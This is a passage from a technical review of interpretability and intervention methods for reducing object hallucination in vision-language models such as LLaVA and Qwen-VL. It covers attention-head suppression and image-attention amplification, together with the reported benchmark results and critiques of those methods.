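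The two studies seem to disagree about where visual information enters the text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kim and colleagues found that it went mainly to the last token and to the tokens of the word "ASSISTANT" just before it, and hardly at all to the question. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking at the last token made no difference, but masking at earlier text positions did. Those positions included the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, so some of the information may take a similar route in both models. The tasks may also explain the difference, since a model that reads a list of options can compare each one with the image before it reaches the end of the prompt.

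Head attribution takes a lot of compute. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it took about 0.81 GPU-hours per photograph, or 160 GPU-hours for 200 photographs. By comparison, Park and colleagues needed only 5 to 10 examples to find nearly the same visual retrieval heads as they found with 200. A practical approach would be to shortlist heads by their attention and then test those by intervention.

### The evidence a claim needs

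To show that a set of heads reads the image, researchers need to change the heads' access to the image without changing their access to the text. The most convincing test hides the region containing the answer from these heads and compares the effect with hiding an equally large region that does not contain it. The test should compare the set with many random sets that have the same number of heads per layer and similar image attention at the positions where the heads act. Researchers should also test sets of different sizes, because hiding the image from a small set may have no measurable effect if the remaining heads carry the same information.

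The questions must also depend on the image. When Kadir and Sonntag converted MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, into multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right answer 73% of the time when given the wrong image. Masking could have little effect on the answers to such questions even if the heads read the image.

Heads that pass all these tests may still have little to do with hallucination, because the tests mostly measured whether a model could identify or locate something in the picture, and none counted invented objects. A direct test would be to mask the heads while the model writes captions or answers questions about absent objects. If the heads supply the evidence that normally prevents hallucination, the model should invent more objects without them. If it invents fewer, the heads may be passing on misleading details, such as a round shape that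 the model mistakes for a bowl.

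## Switching heads off or weakening their attention to text

Several groups have changed attention heads while a model writes new captions or answers, rather than scoring the heads on text already written.

### Cutting attention to text in hallucination heads

Yang and colleagues identified hallucination heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B by ablation, then ran a pilot on 500 COCO images. While the model described each image, they multiplied these heads' attention weights on text by a factor between 0 and 1, or their weights on the image by a factor of up to 3.5. Reducing the heads' attention to text lowered CHAIRi, but increasing their attention to the image had no effect. Reducing attention to text in randomly chosen heads had little effect.

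Setting attention to text to zero was a stronger change than increasing attention to the image 3.5-fold. Hallucination heads put 4.75 times as much attention on text as on the image, so after the increase the text still has about 1.4 times the weight of the image. The pilot therefore doesn't rule out that a larger increase would have helped.

Yang and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that text vectors contain directions that no combination of image vectors can reproduce. Their calculation is hard to interpret because the formula measures how much of one set of vectors lies inside the space spanned by the other, rather than how much lies outside it.

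Setting attention to text to zero at every step also lowered the captions' BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences they share with human captions. Yang and colleagues therefore do it only when a head relies heavily on text. Their method, adaptive deactivation of hallucination heads (AD-HH), repeats three steps for every new token:

1. Compute the attention weights of each of the 20 hallucination heads as usual.
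2. Add up each head's weights on text.
3. If the sum exceeds a threshold τ, set those weights to zero for this token. Otherwise leave the head alone.

The threshold is 0.4 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A head with 0.70 of its attention on text, 0.15 on the image and 0.15 on the system prompt exceeds it, so the head passes on only what it copied from the image and the system prompt. The algorithm does not rescale the remaining weights, which sum to 0.30. AD-HH therefore nearly removes a head that attends mostly to text.

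| Model | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.8 → 29.6 | 13.3 → 8.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 48.6 → 38.8 | 12.4 → 9.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 40.6 → 35.2 | 13.7 → 11.7 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 28.4 → 22.6 | 7.4 → 4.9 |
| Chameleon-30B | 38.0 → 34.8 | 12.6 → 12.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 23.2 → 20.4 | 6.4 → 5.6 |

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model on which the researchers developed AD-HH, hallucination fell by a factor of about 1.7 on both measures. In the other five models, CHAIRs fell by only 8% to 20%. The researchers selected the heads using COCO training images, but AD-HH also lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRs from 43.2 to 35.6 on Nocaps, which includes objects outside COCO.

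AD-HH needs the attention weights themselves, which fast implementations of attention such as FlashAttention never store. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried changing the heads permanently. They fine-tuned only the top 30 hallucination heads and the model's output layer, with a loss that penalises attention to text:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t\Big[-\log P(y_t\mid v,x,y_{<t})+\lambda\sum_{h}\log A_h^{\text{text}}\Big]$$

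The first term is the usual loss for predicting the next word. In the second, A is the total attention that hallucination head h puts on text, and λ is 2. Halving a head's attention to text lowers the loss by 2 × ln 2, or about 1.39, whether the attention falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.2 to 0.1.

After 200 steps, which took less than 3% of the computation of LLaVA's instruction training, CHAIRs had fallen from 51.8 to 35.0. Fine-tuning 30 random heads gave 54.4, and fine-tuning all parameters gave 56.3. These controls are good evidence that the choice of heads matters. The failure of full fine-tuning is surprising, since it also trains the hallucination heads. Perhaps changes in the rest of the network cancelled the benefit.

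### Suppressing the heads that attend least to the image

AD-HH needs captions with labelled objects to find its heads. Sarkar, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Image-Guided Head Suppression*, proposed a rule that needs no labels and selects heads afresh for every token. Their method, SPIN, adds up each head's attention scores on image tokens, keeps the k heads with the highest totals in each layer, and multiplies the output of every head i by

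$$m_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if head } i \text{ is among the top } k\\ \alpha & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Setting α to 0 switches off the remaining heads. With H heads per layer, the suppressed share is r = 1 − k/H. Sarkar and colleagues tuned r, α and the range of layers separately for each model.

| Model | Layers | r | α | CHAIRs | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1–32 | 5% | 0.08 | 44.4 → 26.4 | 77.8 → 77.6 |
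| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1–32 | 5% | 0.01 | 44.4 → 16.6 | 77.8 → 74.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1–20 | 10% | 0 | 41.4 → 29.2 | 78.9 → 79.1 |
| Qwen-VL | 1–20 | 30% | 0.08 | 46.2 → 29.6 | 76.5 → 78.0 |
| Shikra | 1–32 | 40% | 0 | 55.2 → 30.6 | 75.4 → 75.4 |

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, 5% is one or two of the 32 heads in each layer. With the milder setting, CHAIRs fell by 40% and F1 hardly changed. SPIN worked less well when the model sampled words at random instead of choosing the most probable ones.

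The results are sensitive to the settings. When Sarkar and colleagues switched off heads in all layers of LLaVA-1.5-13B, CHAIRs (lower is better) was 45.8 with 5% of heads off, 29.6 with 10% and 41.6 with 15%, compared with 41.4 for the unmodified model. The tuning experiments and the main results have identical scores for the same settings, which suggests that the researchers tuned SPIN on the images they used to evaluate it. If so, the best settings may look better than they would on new images.

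Most of SPIN's effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B came from the first three layers. Switching off 5% of heads in every layer lowered CHAIRs from 44.4 to 17.4, but doing so in every layer except the first three lowered it only to 42.0. Hallucination heads are mostly in later layers, so SPIN's effect evidently comes from different heads.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization*, ranked the heads in each layer of a 7B LLaVA model by image attention, then suppressed either the 15% with the most or the 15% with the least, about five heads per layer. Suppressing the heads with the most image attention roughly doubled hallucination. Suppressing those with the least reduced it considerably, but also shortened the captions and lowered F1.

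Damaging the attention heads doesn't always make a model hallucinate less. But some of the reduction in hallucination probably came from the shorter captions.

The doubling seems to conflict with the masking tests by Kadir and Sonntag, in which Qwen3-VL-8B did not need the 100 heads with the most image attention. Those tests only cut the heads off from the image, whereas suppressing a head also removes what it copies from text. In the masking tests, the model also only had to answer with a single letter.

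Yang, Zhang and colleagues criticise SPIN for ranking heads within each layer, because the head with the least image attention in a good layer may be working properly. They found that most of the 50 heads with the least image attention across the whole model came from a few layers. In one example, suppressing the worst heads across the whole model removed a hallucination that SPIN had left.

One example is weak evidence, and the lowest-ranked heads would cluster even when the caption is correct, because layers differ in how much they attend to the image. The paper's own method, D-LEAF, finds layers with unusually diffuse attention to the image and blends the attention map of the most attentive head into the maps of the weaker heads, instead of switching those heads off.

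### Weakening only the text part of a head's output

Suppressing a whole head also discards whatever it copied from the image. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, avoid this by splitting the head's output. Because the output is a weighted sum of values, it divides exactly into a part from image tokens and a part from text tokens:

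$$O_h=\underbrace{\sum_{j\in\text{image}}\alpha_{h,j}v_{h,j}}_{O_h^{\text{image}}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}\alpha_{h,j}v_{h,j}}_{O_h^{\text{text}}}$$

They call these parts the head's visual route and text route. The method, causal route gating (CRG), first asks how much each route contributes to the model's current choice. Let ℓ(a, b) be the score of that choice when the visual route is multiplied by a and the text route by b. The effects of the two routes are then

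$$\Delta_h^{\text{image}}=\ell(1,1)-\ell(0,1),\qquad \Delta_h^{\text{text}}=\ell(1,1)-\ell(1,0)$$

For captions, ℓ is the log probability of the current word. For yes/no questions, it is the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

Measuring these effects exactly would take two extra runs per head for every word. Cheng and colleagues instead use the gradient of ℓ, which describes how the score responds to small changes in the head's output:

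$$\hat\Delta_h^{\text{image}}=\Big\langle\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial O_h},\,O_h^{\text{image}}\Big\rangle,\qquad \hat\Delta_h^{\text{text}}=\Big\langle\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial O_h},\,O_h^{\text{text}}\Big\rangle$$

One gradient calculation gives the estimates for all heads. They are approximate, because switching off a route is not a small change.

CRG intervenes only in heads whose routes pull in opposite directions. If the text supports the word and the image opposes it, which Cheng and colleagues regard as the hallmark of hallucination, CRG multiplies the text route by a factor between 0 and 0.5. If the image supports the word and the text opposes it, the factor is between 0.5 and 1. The visual route always stays intact. Within each group, CRG selects the few heads that depend least on the image, according to the visual reliance index:

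$$\text{VRI}_h=\frac{|\Delta_h^{\text{image}}|}{|\Delta_h^{\text{image}}|+|\Delta_h^{\text{text}}|}$$

Suppose a head's visual route lowers the log probability of "oven" by 0.1 and its text route raises it by 0.4. The head's index is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Multiplying the text route by 0.25 removes three quarters of its effect, which lowers the log probability by about 0.3 and makes "oven" about 26% less likely.

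In LLaVA-1.5-7B, CRG lowered CHAIRs from 52.8 to 34.2 and CHAIRi from 15.9 to 11.2. Object recall rose from 77.3% to 77.8% and the captions became a little longer, so the model did not improve by naming fewer objects. Accuracy on the adversarial split of POPE rose from 79.0% to 84.4% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 82.8% to 87.0% in the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The conflict explanation is less well supported than the results. When Cheng and colleagues treated only heads in which the text made the current word more likely and the image made it less likely, CHAIRs was 34.7. When they treated only heads with the opposite conflict, it was 35.2, nearly as good. But in those heads the text makes the word less likely, so weakening the text's effect should make the word more likely. Perhaps it helps to weaken the text route of any strongly text-driven head in these layers, whether the text makes the word more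 or less likely. Choosing such heads at random would test this.

CRG also leaves a head unchanged when both routes support the same wrong word. That probably includes cases like LLaVA mistaking papayas for apples and oranges, where the error was already in the image tokens.

### Choosing heads by the format of the question

Most of these methods select heads by the same rule for captions and short answers. Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intervene-All-Paths* that the two depend on different heads. They first prevented all heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B from attending to the image while the model wrote its output. CHAIRi on captions rose from 14.6 to 32.4, but short-answer accuracy on POPE fell by less than two points. When they instead blocked the question tokens from attending to the image, POPE accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing.

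This contrast is partly due to the tasks themselves, since the answer to a POPE question is a single word and the model has little opportunity to attend to the image while writing it. For captions, though, the result is direct evidence that attending to the image during writing prevents many hallucinations.

Their method, AllPath, scores heads in two ways. The text-to-text score measures how much a head's output immediately changes the log probability of a word w, reading the hidden state as the logit lens does:

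$$d_h(w)=\log P(w\mid z+O_h)-\log P(w\mid z),\qquad S_h=\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}[d_h]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{hallucinated}}[d_h]$$

Here z is the hidden state before the layer, and O_h is the head's contribution to it. A low score means the head favours hallucinated words. Computing the scores takes one run for all heads, whereas ablation takes a separate run for each. However, the scores miss any effect a head has through later layers.

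The image-to-text score is based on a head's attention at an object's first mention. It is the head's average attention to the object's region when the object is in the image, minus its average attention to the whole image when the object is absent.

AllPath switches off the heads with the lowest text-to-text scores and doubles the output of those with the highest scores of either kind:

$$\lambda_h=\begin{cases}0 & \text{lowest text-to-text scores}\\ 2 & \text{highest text-to-text or image-to-text scores}\\ 1 & \text{all other heads}\end{cases}$$

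Qian and colleagues switch off 40 heads for captions and 20 for short answers. They select the heads separately for each format, using images that don't appear in the test. Text-to-text rankings of the heads had a correlation of 0.82 between two sets of yes/no questions, but only 0.12 between yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Part of this difference may come from the form of the answers, because a head can affect the words "yes" and "no" without affecting the letters A to D.

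In LLaVA-1.5-7B, AllPath lowered CHAIRs from 52.2 to 26.6 and CHAIRi from 14.6 to 7.2, and raised accuracy on the adversarial split of POPE from 80.9% to 82.8%. AD-HH, which uses heads identified from captions, lowered CHAIRs to 33.2 in the same set-up but left POPE accuracy at 80.9%. This fits the claim that different formats need different heads.

AllPath strengthens some heads and switches off others, so its main results don't separate the effects of the two changes. On POPE, strengthening seems to matter more. Reducing the output of the harmful heads by only 20%, instead of switching them off, lowered accuracy on the random split from 87.2% to 86.8%, still well above the unmodified model's 85.1%. Qian and colleagues did not run this comparison on captions, where switching heads off may contribute more.

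### How the selection rules differ

*Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (Tang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisFlow, which selects heads only once, while the model processes the prompt. It picks heads whose attention to text or to the system prompt exceeds a threshold, lowers those weights and rescales the rest so that all the weights again sum to one. This moves some of the removed attention to the image, unlike in AD-HH. VisFlow also amplifies attention to selected image tokens, so its overall scores don't show how much the change to the heads contributes.

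| Method | What selects the heads | When | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-HH | Ablation | Fixed list, with a threshold for each token | Attention to text becomes zero |
| Fine-tuning of hallucination heads | Ablation | Fixed list | Training reduces attention to text |
| SPIN | Attention to the image | Every token | The whole output shrinks |
| CRG | Gradient | Every token | The text part of the output shrinks |
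| AllPath | Direct effect on words, and attention | Fixed list for each format | Some heads go silent, others double |
| VisFlow | Attention to text or the system prompt | Once per prompt | Attention to text or the system prompt falls |

MACI combines a fixed list of heads, found by patching, with a detector that decides for each question whether to switch them off.

Selecting heads by attention takes little compute and needs no labels, but Zohrabi and colleagues found that low image attention is a poor sign of hallucination once position is held constant. A head can also pick up visual information from text positions. Ablation and gradients are more relevant because they measure a head's effect on the output. However, a list of heads based on ablation may not suit other kinds of question, and a gradient gives only a local estimate of the effect.

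The methods also act in different parts of the model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, AD-HH changes heads mostly in the middle and deep layers, while SPIN gets nearly all of its effect from the first three layers. CRG worked best on POPE when applied to layers 8 to 19, and VisFlow reduces attention to text only in the first eight layers. Since several of these choices lower CHAIR by similar amounts, a successful intervention is weak evidence that hallucination originates in the chosen heads. Hallucinated words may depend on text information that passes through many heads in turn, in which case weakening it at any of several points would help.

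### Why CHAIR scores from different papers compare only roughly

Three of the studies tested PAI, a method that raises attention to the image, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table shows their CHAIRs scores.

| Study | Unmodified | PAI | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | 44.4 | 27.2 | 26.4 (SPIN) |
| Qian and colleagues | 52.2 | 28.8 | 26.6 (AllPath) |
| Cheng and colleagues | 52.8 | 39.1 | 34.2 (CRG) |

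PAI's score varies by almost 12 points. CRG beat PAI by about five points when the same researchers tested both, but comparing CRG's 34.2 with the 27.2 that Sarkar and colleagues report for PAI would suggest that PAI is better (lower is better).

Chance explains some of the variation. With 500 captions, a CHAIRs score near 50 has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so two random samples of images can differ by five or six points. The limit on caption length also matters, as it did for Sandhu and colleagues. The limit was 64 tokens for Tang and colleagues, 128 for Yang and colleagues, and 512 for both Qian and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues.

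The settings of a competing method can matter even more. On Qwen-VL-Chat, Qian and colleagues measured a CHAIRs (lower is better) of 17.2 for PAI and 34.2 for AllPath. But PAI also shortened the average caption from 98.1 to 36.8 and lowered F1 from 76.4 to 70.1, while AllPath kept the length at 91.0 and raised F1 to 77.2. When Cheng and colleagues tested PAI on the same model, its captions averaged 96.3 in length, and its CHAIRs was 37.2.

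Tang and colleagues report that VisFlow raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 on POPE's adversarial split from 73.5 to 84.4. As with IRI, much of this gain may come from a weak baseline, because LLaVA-1.5's developers had reported an F1 close to the higher figure for the unmodified model.

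## Raising attention to the image

Amplification gives the image more influence by raising attention on image tokens directly, rather than by weakening a head's attention to text. Most amplification methods act on every head in a range of layers, so they don't need a list of hallucination heads.

### Before or after the softmax

If a researcher adds a constant c to a head's score for every image token before the softmax, the image's share of the attention changes from p to

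$$p'=\frac{e^{c}\,p}{e^{c}\,p+(1-p)}$$

Adding log 2 to the image tokens' attention scores before the softmax doubles the odds, which are the ratio of attention on the image to attention on the text. A head with 0.20 of its attention on the image has odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Doubling the odds to 0.50 raises the image's share to 0.33 and lowers the text's share from 0.80 to 0.67. A head with only 0.01 of its attention on the image reaches 0.02, so nearly all of its attention stays on the text.

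Doubling the image weights after the softmax raises the image's total to 0.40 and leaves the text at 0.80, for a sum of 1.20. Dividing both by 1.20 gives the same shares as before, 0.33 and 0.67. Without this division, the head copies twice as much from the image as it did originally and the same amount from the text. Its output can then be larger than later layers usually receive, which may have side effects.

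### PAI and the strength of the boost

Many later methods build on PAI (Pay Attention to Image), which Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024) introduced in *Paying More Attention to Image*. They noticed that LLaVA often writes the same hallucinated word when given only the preceding text, without the image, and called this "text inertia".

PAI changes the score s of each image token j before the softmax:

$$\tilde s_j=s_j+\alpha\,|s_j|$$

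The absolute value ensures that negative scores rise too. With α = 0.5, a score of 4 becomes 6 and a score of −4 becomes −2. PAI does this in all heads except those in the early layers.

Liu and colleagues expect heads with low attention to the image to receive a smaller boost, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, because the boost depends on the absolute size of the scores while the softmax depends only on the differences between them. For example, if one head gives an image token a score of 1 and a text token a score of 2, and another head gives them 5 and 6, both heads put 0.27 of their attention on the image. With α = 0.5, the share rises to 0.38 in the first head and 0.82 in the second.

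PAI also compares the model's prediction with the one it makes without the image. If ℓ is the score of a candidate next word, the new score is

$$\tilde\ell=\gamma\,\ell_{\text{with image}}-(\gamma-1)\,\ell_{\text{without image}}$$

Suppose "oven" scores 5.0 with the image and 6.0 without it, while "refrigerator" scores 4.8 with the image and 2.8 without it. With γ = 1.1, "oven" drops to 4.9 and "refrigerator" rises to 5.0, so the model writes "refrigerator". This comparison requires running the model twice for every word.

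The strength of the boost matters a lot. The next table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 with γ = 1.1. The last column is the object recall implied by the F1 score, assuming precision is one minus CHAIRi.

| α | CHAIRs | F1 | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 46.2 | 75.9 | 68% |
| 0.4 | 42.4 | 76.9 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 24.6 | 74.7 | 62% |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 62.6 | 47% |

As α rose from 0.4 to 0.5, hallucination fell sharply and recall began to drop. At 0.6, the captions left out more than half of the objects. At 0.7, the responses became so unbalanced that the researchers stopped the experiment. With α at only 0.1, CHAIRs was 47.4, so the comparison with the text-only prediction contributed little in this model.

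The best strength also varies by model. Liu and colleagues used 0.6 for Shikra and 0.2 for MiniGPT-4, which has only 32 image tokens. CHAIRs fell from 51.2 to 37.6 in Shikra and from 32.8 to 26.3 in MiniGPT-4.

*PAINT* (2025) criticises PAI for boosting all image tokens by the same factor, which can amplify noise along with useful evidence. *Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) describes hallucinations that occur when a model attends too much to the image or too much to the text. If this is right, the best amount of image attention varies from word to word.

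### Boosting what several heads attend to

Jiang and colleagues observed in examples that when LLaVA-1.5 correctly wrote "bus", different heads attended to the bus. When it hallucinated "people", the heads attended to different objects. Their heads-guided method therefore shares information between the heads of a layer. Each head h adds the same amount to its score for image token i:

$$\tilde s_{h,i}=s_{h,i}+\frac{\alpha}{H}\sum_{h'=1}^{H}|s_{h',i}|$$

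The formula boosts a token's score according to the average size of its scores across heads, not how much the heads agree. If four heads give a token scores of 4, 4, 4 and 4, the average is 4 and the boost with α = 0.5 is 2. Scores of 8, 0, 0 and 0 give a boost of 1, but scores of 8, 8, 0 and 0 give a boost of 2, the same as when all four heads agree. Scores of −4 in all four heads also give a boost of 2, even though they mean that every head gives the token low attention.

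The choice of layers had a large effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Layers boosted | CHAIRs | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 76.7 |
| 0–4 | 31.0 | 77.1 |
| 5–18 | 25.0 | 76.1 |
| 19–26 | 53.4 | 77.5 |
| 27–31 | 53.4 | 77.2 |

Boosting the later layers did not improve CHAIRs. Within layers 5 to 18, sharing information between heads added little in this model, since PAI's simpler formula reached a CHAIRs of 26.6 without it. The difference was much larger in Shikra, where the heads-guided method scored 23.8 and PAI scored 45.8, but the heads-guided method also lowered F1 from 75.3 to 72.7. A stronger boost may explain part of its advantage in Shikra.

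Jiang and colleagues also varied the limit on caption length, which helps show where the improvement comes from. Recall is again implied by F1.

| Method | CHAIRs, 64 tokens | CHAIRs, 128 tokens | Recall, 64 tokens | Recall, 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 23.8 | 52.4 | 63% | 70% |
| PAI | 19.8 | 24.2 | 61% | 63% |
| Heads-guided | 18.2 | 24.8 | 61% | 64% |

Most of the benefit comes after the first 64 tokens. The text beyond that point raises recall by about 7 points and CHAIRs by 29 in the unmodified model, compared with about 2 and 4 points with PAI. With PAI, the model therefore makes fewer errors for each real object it adds, but it also adds far fewer real objects. One reason may be that PAI makes models describe the same things again in consecutive sentences, as Zheng and colleagues found.

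He and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking the Code of Hallucination in LVLMs with Vision-aware Head Divergence*, select heads by how much the image affects their output instead of by how much they attend to it. Their method, vision-aware head reinforcement, compares each head's output with and without the image and strengthens the heads whose output changes most. This can identify a head that barely attends to the image but picks up visual information from text positions. However, the method strengthens the head's whole output, including whatever the head copied from text.

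### Acting only on certain words

Three more recent methods try to avoid changing words that the model would have got right anyway.

Context-aware Attention Intervention (CAI), which Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe in *See Only When Needed*, acts when the model seems uncertain. In each late layer, it uses the logit lens to predict the next word from the hidden state. If the entropy of this prediction is above a threshold, it boosts the image tokens in the next layer. The boost has the same form as in PAI, except that α varies by token:

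$$\tilde s_i=s_i+w_i\,|s_i|,\qquad w_i=\sigma(\cos(v_i,h))$$

Here v_i is the image token, h is the hidden state of the latest text token in the lowest layer, and σ is the sigmoid function. The formula is meant to boost only the relevant region, but a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so w_i always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and even the least relevant token gets a considerable boost. The latest token is also the word before the one the model is about to choose, so when the model is choosing the word after "a", the formula compares the image with "a".

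Lei and colleagues found that amplification alone lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs from 56.6 to 43.6 with CAI, but only to 54.8 with PAI. The PAI result is far above the 26.6 that Jiang and colleagues measured. Because PAI's effect rises steeply between α = 0.4 and 0.5, small differences in set-up could explain much of the gap. The decoding method may also matter, since CHAIRs fell by 22 points with greedy decoding but by 15 with random sampling in the original PAI experiments.

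On POPE, most of CAI's gain came from the comparison with the text-only prediction. Amplification alone raised the average score from 74.8 to 77.1, and adding the comparison raised it to 83.7. CAI misses errors that the model makes with high confidence. In one example, LLaVA hallucinated a plane, and CAI did not intervene because the entropy stayed below the threshold.

*Conscious Gaze*, by Bu, Yuan and Zhang (2025), acts when the choice between candidate words depends on combining the image with the text. For each of the 40 to 60 most likely next words y, it computes

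$$I_y=\ell_y(\text{image, text})-\ell_y(\text{image})-\ell_y(\text{text})+\ell_y(\text{neither})$$

where each ℓ is the word's score with only the listed inputs available. If "dog" scores 9, 3, 4 and 2 in these four conditions, its interaction is 9 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 4. If "cat" scores 5, 3, 4 and 2, its interaction is 0. When the interactions differ enough between candidates, the method boosts image tokens in the middle layers, using the same formula as Jiang and colleagues.

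In InstructBLIP, this happened for 48% of tokens. Hallucinations were three times as common at these tokens as elsewhere (24.2% against 8.1%). But 83% of the triggers were nouns or verbs, and a word like "the" cannot be a hallucinated object, so part of this difference reflects the type of word.

*Conscious Gaze* raised InstructBLIP's F1 on POPE from 80.3 to 83.7. Boosting attention to the image at every token reached 82.4, so about two thirds of the gain didn't depend on choosing when to boost, although constant boosting made the text less varied and less fluent. In LLaVA-1.5, F1 rose by 6.7 points when the model sampled words at random, but by only 1.1 points with beam search, where the baseline was much higher. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from making random sampling less erratic.

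AFIP (Attention-Focused Approach for Improved Image Perception) decides separately for each head. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) present it in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*. They attribute hallucination to heads that attend to different parts of the image and to attention that fades as the text grows. Their correction is

$$\tilde s_{h,i}=s_{h,i}+G_h\,(m_i-\alpha v_i+\gamma c_{h,i})$$

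The terms m_i and v_i are the mean and variance of the absolute scores that the layer's most responsive heads give to image token i. The term c_{h,i} is the head's own score for that token at one of the last eight steps, and it restores some of the head's earlier attention. The switch G_h is 1 if the head's highest text score exceeds its highest image score by less than a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

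AFIP leaves a head alone when text strongly dominates its attention, so that the model can still finish sentences normally. AD-HH, by contrast, intervenes only when a head attends heavily to text.

| Method | Acts when | Layers | CHAIRs in LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI, amplification only | The prediction in a layer is uncertain | Late | 56.6 → 43.6 |
| *Conscious Gaze* | Candidate words differ in their interaction | Middle | 54.2 → 51.5 |
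| AFIP | Text does not dominate the head too strongly | Middle to last | 55.4 → 16.8 |

CAI and *Conscious Gaze* change all heads in the layers they modify, while AFIP changes only the heads that pass its test. The caption limit was 128 tokens for CAI and 512 for the other two.

AFIP's result is by far the lowest, but the main comparison reports precision and not recall, and a method can lower CHAIRs by mentioning fewer objects. PAI reached an even lower 7.8 by leaving out more than half of them. AFIP's scores at different length limits are also inconsistent. CHAIRs fell from 21.6 at 128 tokens to 15.0 at 256, but with greedy decoding a higher limit only lets the same captions continue, which cannot lower CHAIRs. The runs probably used different images or settings.

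### A large gain after an image swap

In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models look at the image again when they write something like "let me check the figure again". They let a model reason about one image, added such a sentence, and replaced the image with a similar one that had a different correct answer. The model continued from its old reasoning.

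They also repeated the test while doubling the attention weights on image tokens in all layers and heads for the rest of the response. The table shows accuracy on 800 image pairs for two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Version | New image alone | After the swap | Swap, attention doubled | Swap, user asks the model to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 54.5% | 58.2% |
| Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 54.8% | 67.5% |

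Doubling image attention recovered 18.2 of the 39.4 points that the Thinking version had lost, which is good evidence that low image attention contributed to the errors. A request from the user worked even better, and it raised image attention much more than the model's own sentence did. But such a request also implies that the model's earlier reasoning may be wrong.

### No gain on natural photographs

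In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) studied images that contradict what a model expects, such as one of a pirate with an eagle instead of a parrot on his shoulder. They measured the margin, which is the score of the answer the image supports minus the score of the expected answer.

In each model, they selected the 20 heads whose outputs most favoured the image's answer and steered their attention towards the unexpected object. This raised the margin by 0.82 to 1.45 in three LLaVA-type models. Steering the same heads towards a random region changed the margin by at most 0.15.

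The benefit disappeared on NaturalBench, a set of yes/no questions about ordinary photographs. Each question comes with two photographs that have different answers, so the answer the model would give without an image is wrong for one of them. On the items where that answer is wrong, the three models were right only 40% to 47% of the time. Steering attention to the object named in the question raised their accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points.

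### What could explain the difference

Doubling attention gives more weight to the whole image, while steering favours one object. About three quarters of a sample of 300 NaturalBench questions involved a second object or a relation, so steering towards one object could draw attention away from the other. Vankadaru and DuTell found direct evidence of this problem with images of objects at unusual sizes, where steering towards the object lowered the margin in all three models. This may be because judging an object's size requires looking at what surrounds it.

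The amount of text before the answer probably matters as well. In the swap test, the image competes with a long chain of reasoning, and accuracy rose steadily as Shi and colleagues kept less of that reasoning. A yes/no answer is the first word the model writes, so the image has no earlier reasoning to compete with. The original PAI results show a similar pattern. With beam search, PAI raised LLaVA's accuracy on POPE by 1.4 points for single questions and by 2.9 points when several questions formed one conversation.

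But amplifying attention to the image does not always help when text and image conflict. It did little for the models that Lyu and colleagues misled with a false sentence. This may be because they changed fewer layers than Shi and colleagues did, or because the models already attended to the image enough.

The choice of heads and layers could explain some of the failures. Vankadaru and DuTell replaced hidden states with those from a grayscale copy of the image, one band of layers at a time. In early layers, replacing the states affected the answer only at the image tokens. In late layers, it affected the answer mostly at the position where the model writes its answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two effects were equal at 58% of the model's depth, around layer 18 or 19.

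By that point, much of the relevant evidence has already moved out of the image tokens. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that boosting helps up to layer 18 but not after. It may also help explain why Yang and colleagues saw no benefit from raising image attention in hallucination heads, which are mostly in the middle and deep layers. CAI is an exception, since it reduces hallucination by acting in late layers. The 20 heads in the steering experiment are also mostly in late layers, and steering them raised the margin.

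Strengthening the output of those 20 heads had a limited effect too. Vankadaru and DuTell tripled each head's deviation from its average output, which corrected 12% to 33% of the cases where the model had wrongly given the expected answer. This worked better than strengthening random heads from the same layers in eight of nine models. On a second dataset, it worked better in only five of nine, and it also turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

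Amplification can only help if the image tokens contain the information the model needs. The image tokens in the swap test did, since the models usually answered correctly when they saw the new image alone. There is no comparable check for the LLaVA models on NaturalBench. Vankadaru and DuTell found that restoring a blurred object raised the share of cases in which models followed the image by 10 to 35 percentage points. Sharpening the object in a clear image didn't help, which suggests that the evidence was already available but the model gave it too little weight.

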